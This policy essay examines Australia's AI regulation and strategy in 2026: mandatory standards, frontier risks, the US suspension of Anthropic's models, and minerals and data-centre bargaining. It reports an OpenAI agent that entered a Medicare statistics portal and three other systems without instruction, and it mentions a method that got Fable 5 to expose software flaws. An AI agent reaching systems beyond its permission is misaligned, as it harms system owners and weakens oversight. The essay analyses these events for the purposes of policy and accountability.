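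In July the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said the institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI". He also said the time to deal with models that deceive or go their own way was while such behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab". The government didn't know that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its websites nearly four weeks earlier.

Policy changed that same week, when Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI in his speech *AI in Australia's interests*. An Office of AI in the prime minister's department would design the standards, and legislation would follow in early 2027. The law firm White & Case headed its summary "Australia changes course", and its *Australian AI Update* dates the speech to 15 July. But the standards were mostly about data centres and copyright. Large new data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the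 grid as they took out, and AI companies could not train on Australian books, music or news without the creator's control. Albanese said the government would not try to legislate for every possible risk, and he proposed no tests for AI models.

In reply, the Lowy Institute's *The Prime Minister has opened the right AI debate* welcomed the stand on copyright but called for standards on AI systems too, especially in health, justice, defence and government decisions. It said developers and users should have to produce evidence before anyone trusts a system with such work. It also said the person overseeing a system must understand it well enough to question it and have the authority to overrule it. The article accepted that Australia need not build everything itself, which is more realistic than Gribble's call in December for the country to develop its own sovereign AI.

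Meanwhile, the government kept revising existing laws. The Attorney-General's Department lists a digital duty of care for AI companies, further privacy reform and safety at work among the government's consumer safety priorities, released on 20 July. A month later, parliament appointed a joint committee on AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

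### The Medicare breach under both approaches

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the agent reached both public and non-public material without a human telling it to. The agent also got into three other systems. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI knew by August, but the government heard only in September, in a short email to a public inbox. Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details.

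Existing law handles this case badly. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access requires that someone meant to gain access and knew they had no permission. An AI agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional, so a prosecutor would have to prove intent within the company. Privacy law helps little where no personal information is involved. The duty to report a data breach generally falls on the organisation whose data was exposed, which didn't know about this breach. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported calls for a prosecution, but OpenAI will face no criminal penalties, and Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

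Copying the EU's or California's rules might not have helped much. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. California's mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. A developer could plausibly argue that some unpublished statistics met neither definition.

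The official review of the breach, whose 18 recommendations the government accepted in November, goes further. It says the government should consider making it compulsory to report "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" within a set time, even if no one was hurt. It also suggests legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, and a possible "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. Prosecutors don't have to show that the company intended the crime, and the company is not convicted if it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent it. In an AI case, the argument would be about whether the developer had taken reasonable steps.

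A reporting deadline would probably have brought the news forward by some weeks, but it would not have helped between June and August, when OpenAI itself apparently hadn't noticed. Another of the government's planned duties, to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, would be more useful for that period. Companies would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), and a new regulator could fine those that refused. Governments have had to ask for this kind of access since Bletchley, and this requirement would make it a legal obligation.

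Albanese called Australia a "first mover", but the EU and California already regulate frontier developers. The law is still a plan, and the government has not said how large the fines would be. Accepting a recommendation to "consider" an offence also commits the government to very little. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines can hurt such rich companies and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable.

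The regulatory upheaval Gribble warned of in December came within a year, but the first trouble came from a frontier model rather than the workplace algorithms Gribble expected. The planned safety duties apply to the few companies that build such models. Hospitals and employers that use them would still be subject mainly to existing law, and the government has not revived the guardrails that would have required them to test the models first.

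## Frontier AI risk and what Australia can do about it

Tom Barber's April 2026 article for the Lowy Institute begins with Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The United States and Israel had spent years and billions of dollars on the operation, which exploited four "zero-days", software flaws that the developer hasn't yet found or fixed. Barber argues that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could now find such flaws and chain them into attacks without human help. The model gained this skill through general improvements in coding and reasoning, not through specific training, so nobody can be sure what skills the next model will gain.

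Barber also argues that AI can give detailed instructions to someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon. In nuclear command systems, faster threat assessment can leave leaders less time to decide, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. Software that advises on these decisions can also gradually come to make them. Experts consider AGI a realistic possibility before 2030. An AGI that improves itself would probably lead soon afterwards to superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field.

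Barber wants Australia to draw on its renewable energy, stable democracy and independent courts to become a dependable host for data centres, and to use that position to influence global safety rules. He doesn't explain what Canberra would ask for, or what it would do if an American company refused.

### Has AI made biological weapons easier to build?

Barber writes that the knowledge needed to assemble a new pathogen used to be rare and that AI has "essentially democratised" it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google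 and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants received no instructions and had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

Four of the 77 people who could use AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could not. METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on the trial, reports that the result surprised many experts. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

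AI helped a little along the way. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it got that far. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. But so few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of doing so. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

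On biology tasks done on a computer, however, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that AI agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. If machines take over more of the laboratory handling, the obstacle that stopped most of the volunteers will matter less.

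The models have also improved since the trial. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, records that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that a later version, Mythos 5.1, had this ability but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June it had already called the judgment about new weapons "much less clear" for Mythos 5. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has narrowed the new-weapons threshold to replacing scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model could help (Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

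These assessments support Barber more strongly than the trial does, but they are a developer's judgments of its own models and don't show that amateurs have succeeded. "Democratised" was too strong a word in April 2026. People with some training are the more immediate worry, because they can tell when a model is wrong and already know how to handle the equipment.

### What the expert surveys show

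Barber also cites a survey in which a vast majority of Australian experts considered current measures inadequate. The description matches a 2025 survey by Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for stronger AI safety policy. The charity asked 64 specialists in AI, policy, security and law about five threats. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that 78–93% of them, depending on the threat, called the government's measures inadequate. The specialists put the chance that AI would cause harm by giving people access to dangerous capabilities at 40–50% over five years, and the chance of harm from losing control of an AI system at 10–20%.

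Those odds are less alarming than they sound. The survey counted any event that killed more than nine people or cost more than A$20 million, and a bad software failure could cost that much. The 64 answers are also informed guesses about events with almost no precedent, collected by an organisation that has its own view on the issue.

The survey was more useful for finding gaps in the law. One threat it covered was an AI agent that exceeds its authority. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) gives the example of an agent that breaks into confidential databases while doing market research. The Medicare breach ten months later followed much the same pattern. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government, had wanted a gap analysis before any new guardrails. Good Ancestors saw the gap as the lack of a regulator for general-purpose models.

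The University of Queensland (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, while expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying. This is a weaker case because the figure for flying comes from counting crashes, while the one for AI comes mostly from opinions about disasters that haven't happened.

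### Can deterrence stop a race to AGI?

Barber treats AGI as something for Australia to prepare for. The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), apparently by David Tan, is about why the United States and China might build it before it is safe. During the Cold War, neither side could destroy all of the other's submarines and missile silos, so a surprise attack would have been suicidal. Tan argues that AGI removes this protection. The first country to build it could improve it at machine speed, sabotage its rival's work and lock the rival out of its own military networks. Each side therefore has a reason to deploy an unsafe system before the other does. Tan calls this the "suicide region" and says the rational move is to ignore the risk, because a catastrophe would harm both sides while only the winner of the race would benefit.

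That last step doesn't follow. Suppose that two countries race, with a 50% chance of a catastrophe that destroys both and otherwise an even chance of winning. If one drops out, the other can take more care, and the risk falls to 30%. Staying in gives a country a 25% chance of winning but adds 20 percentage points of risk. If losing counts as zero, racing makes sense only if the catastrophe is less than 1.25 times as bad as winning is good. A government that feared extinction much more than defeat would drop out. The decision therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about the danger, and better evidence could change those beliefs.

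Tan also assumes the winner's advantage would be total, but submarines on patrol are hard to find, and hacking a rival's networks doesn't destroy them. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* notes that North Korea resists coercion even though the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic resources. Winter-Levy and Lalwani still think fast progress could open "windows of vulnerability", and want governments to check nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit.

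Tan doesn't consider the deterrence plan described in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Under this plan, the United States would threaten to retaliate against any rival project aimed at superintelligence, and expand its cyberattack and surveillance capabilities to make the threat credible. The threat would come before anyone had won the race, so it wouldn't depend on the loser being able to strike back. But the United States would need to know how far a secret project had got, and a mistake could start the conflict the threat was meant to prevent. If China adopted the same policy, a data centre in Australia that trained American models would be an obvious target.

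Tan ends by calling for a "fundamental restructuring of the game" but doesn't say what the new game would be.

### Nineteen days in June

Washington had some control over access to Anthropic's strongest models even before it used export controls. When Anthropic asked to share Mythos Preview with more partners, the US government refused, according to The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*. Australia waited two months for access.

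On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Washington time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. An official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone. The company complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the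 order a misunderstanding.

Anthropic then tested the Amazon method and found that older, weaker models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

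Richard Marles, the Australian defence minister, called the controls "teething problems". The immediate damage was small because Anthropic's other models stayed online. But Australians may have been lucky in how Washington wrote the order. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, academics at the Queensland University of Technology, point out that cloud companies know where their users are but not their citizenship. An order based on location would be much easier to obey. It could cut off Australia while leaving Americans at home connected, and American customers would then have less reason to demand that access be restored.

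### Agency, dependence or ownership?

The Lowy Institute published *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* in the weeks after the shutdown. The paper argues for stopping any one country from dominating through AI, and says that competing with the superpowers across the board is unrealistic. Instead of AI sovereignty, it proposes *AI agency*, the Tech Policy Design Institute's term for a country's ability to influence AI outcomes in its own interest, whether or not it owns the technology. By this measure Australia is already strong in critical minerals and specialised datasets, and weaker in computing infrastructure.

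Australia would turn its agency into influence by using *chokepoints*, which are scarce inputs such as chips, minerals and energy that give their holders bargaining power. It would work with like-minded countries, because domination gets harder as more countries hold a stake.

*To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, had argued against this idea in mid-June. It says that bargaining with minerals implies a threat to withhold them, and that Australian minerals "do not compel reciprocity" from a country that controls frontier models. The article concludes that "managed dependency" is not enough, and calls for Australia to identify the technologies it must control itself and then build them.

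Two months later, Hannah Merchant (2026) defended almost exactly that phrase in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. Merchant argues that Australia will depend on American models whatever it does, so it should negotiate the terms. The report proposes agreements with the US government, the leading laboratories and the data centre companies to secure the same models that Americans get, and guaranteed computing capacity in Australia for sensitive uses. One precedent is AUKUS, the defence pact with the United States and Britain, under which Washington exempted Australia from many defence export licences.

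Merchant agrees with the ASPI author that threats would fail, because Australia's assets are valuable to the United States only while Washington trusts Australia. Australia's bargaining power therefore has to come from being useful. That is a sensible way for an ally to negotiate, but it offers little protection if the United States changes its mind. Merchant gives the example of the American technology deal with Britain, which Washington was able to suspend over unrelated trade disputes.

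Others at ASPI want a fallback. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) proposes that the government buy a stake in an Australian developer, become its main customer, and make foreign data centre companies reserve capacity for Australian use. The proposal is modelled on France's Mistral, which supplies the French armed forces on infrastructure that France controls. In *We Need to Hedge Against Controlling China and Messy US on AI* (2026), ASPI's David Wroe prefers a partnership with Japan.

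Merchant replies that even A$5 billion would buy only a model behind the frontier, which Australia wouldn't need while it had access to better ones and which would be too weak to replace them if access were restricted. That is right for cyber defence, where the attacker may have the best model. It is less convincing for processing welfare claims or summarising documents, which a slightly older model can do well. Australia may not need to build that model. It could run an open-weight one on its own servers. *Sovereignty by Download*, a CIGI paper, describes other countries doing this with Chinese models, though Swiss and French models would raise fewer security worries. A tested backup would cost far less than a national champion and would protect against much of the risk that the June shutdown exposed.

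### Who could replace Australia?

To provide leverage, Merchant says, an asset must be essential to AI, hard to engineer around, and scarce. For minerals, scarcity depends on processing rather than mining, and China handles about 90% of the world's rare earth processing and 98% of its gallium production. The United States wants supplies from elsewhere, so Merchant estimates Australia's future share of processed supply outside China.

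| Processed mineral | Projection for | Australia's share outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 2030 | about 68% |
| Dysprosium and terbium | 2030 | about 40% |
| Gallium | 2028–29 | about 32%, or 55% with a second plant |
| Lithium | 2030 | about 14% |

Merchant thinks only neodymium and praseodymium, used in magnets, give Australia a strong enough position now. For lithium, Chile and Argentina together would have about 62% of the supply outside China. Even the estimate for the two magnet metals includes Australian-owned production abroad, and all the estimates assume that companies finish the announced plants on time and run them at full capacity. In a March article for the Lowy Institute, Brent Jackson gave a reason to doubt this when he described Australian refining as decades behind China's.

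Data centres are easier to replace. American cloud companies have disclosed commitments of about US$36 billion in India and US$18 billion in Japan, compared with US$16.5 billion in Australia, and they are also building across Southeast Asia. Merchant therefore suggests that Australia aim to host the training of American frontier models, which requires much more trust than answering users' questions. Among the Five Eyes intelligence partners, only Canada has comparable land and energy. But in 2025 Washington backed a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, so a host doesn't have to belong to Five Eyes.

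A hub also needs the right laws. Merchant wants special copyright arrangements for AI training, which would conflict with Albanese's July promise to creators. Conditions such as his energy rules also make Australia a less attractive site, and Barber would add safety rules.

The two plans also have a deeper conflict. Merchant says that the United States would have to trust Australia not to use its legal power over the data centres against American interests. Barber's plan works only if Australia is sometimes willing to do that, for example by refusing to host the training of a model that its developer hasn't tested properly. Australia could avoid the conflict by agreeing on safety conditions before construction starts, when the company can still choose another site, the government can still say no, and both sides have much less to lose.

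### Why would Washington or Beijing sign a treaty?

*Power dilution* also suggests a comprehensive global treaty with provisions for sharing the windfalls of AI. The article doesn't say who would pay, how anyone would measure the gains, or what would happen to a country that stopped paying. Most of the money would presumably come from American companies, and the United States has already voted against a UN scientific panel that has no power over them.

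China might find it easier to support the principle, since it has less to give up while its companies are behind, but accepting inspections would be harder. Australian minerals wouldn't help much to persuade Beijing, because their value comes from being an alternative to Chinese supply. At best, they give Australia some influence over the United States, one of the two countries that matter.

The best reason for either power to sign is insurance. Neither can be certain of winning, so each might promise to share the gains if it came first in return for a guaranteed share if it came second. Such a deal would be easiest to make before one side had a clear lead. But the loser would need some way to make the winner keep its promise. If Tan is right about AGI, it would have none, and the treaty would fail just when the other countries needed it. If the advantage builds more slowly, other countries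 could still use trade and market access to enforce a deal.

Even then, a broad treaty would be difficult. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, casts doubt on whether traditional arms control suits this race. Australia would have a better chance with narrower agreements on dangers that both powers share, such as engineered pandemics, where neither has to give up its lead to be safer.
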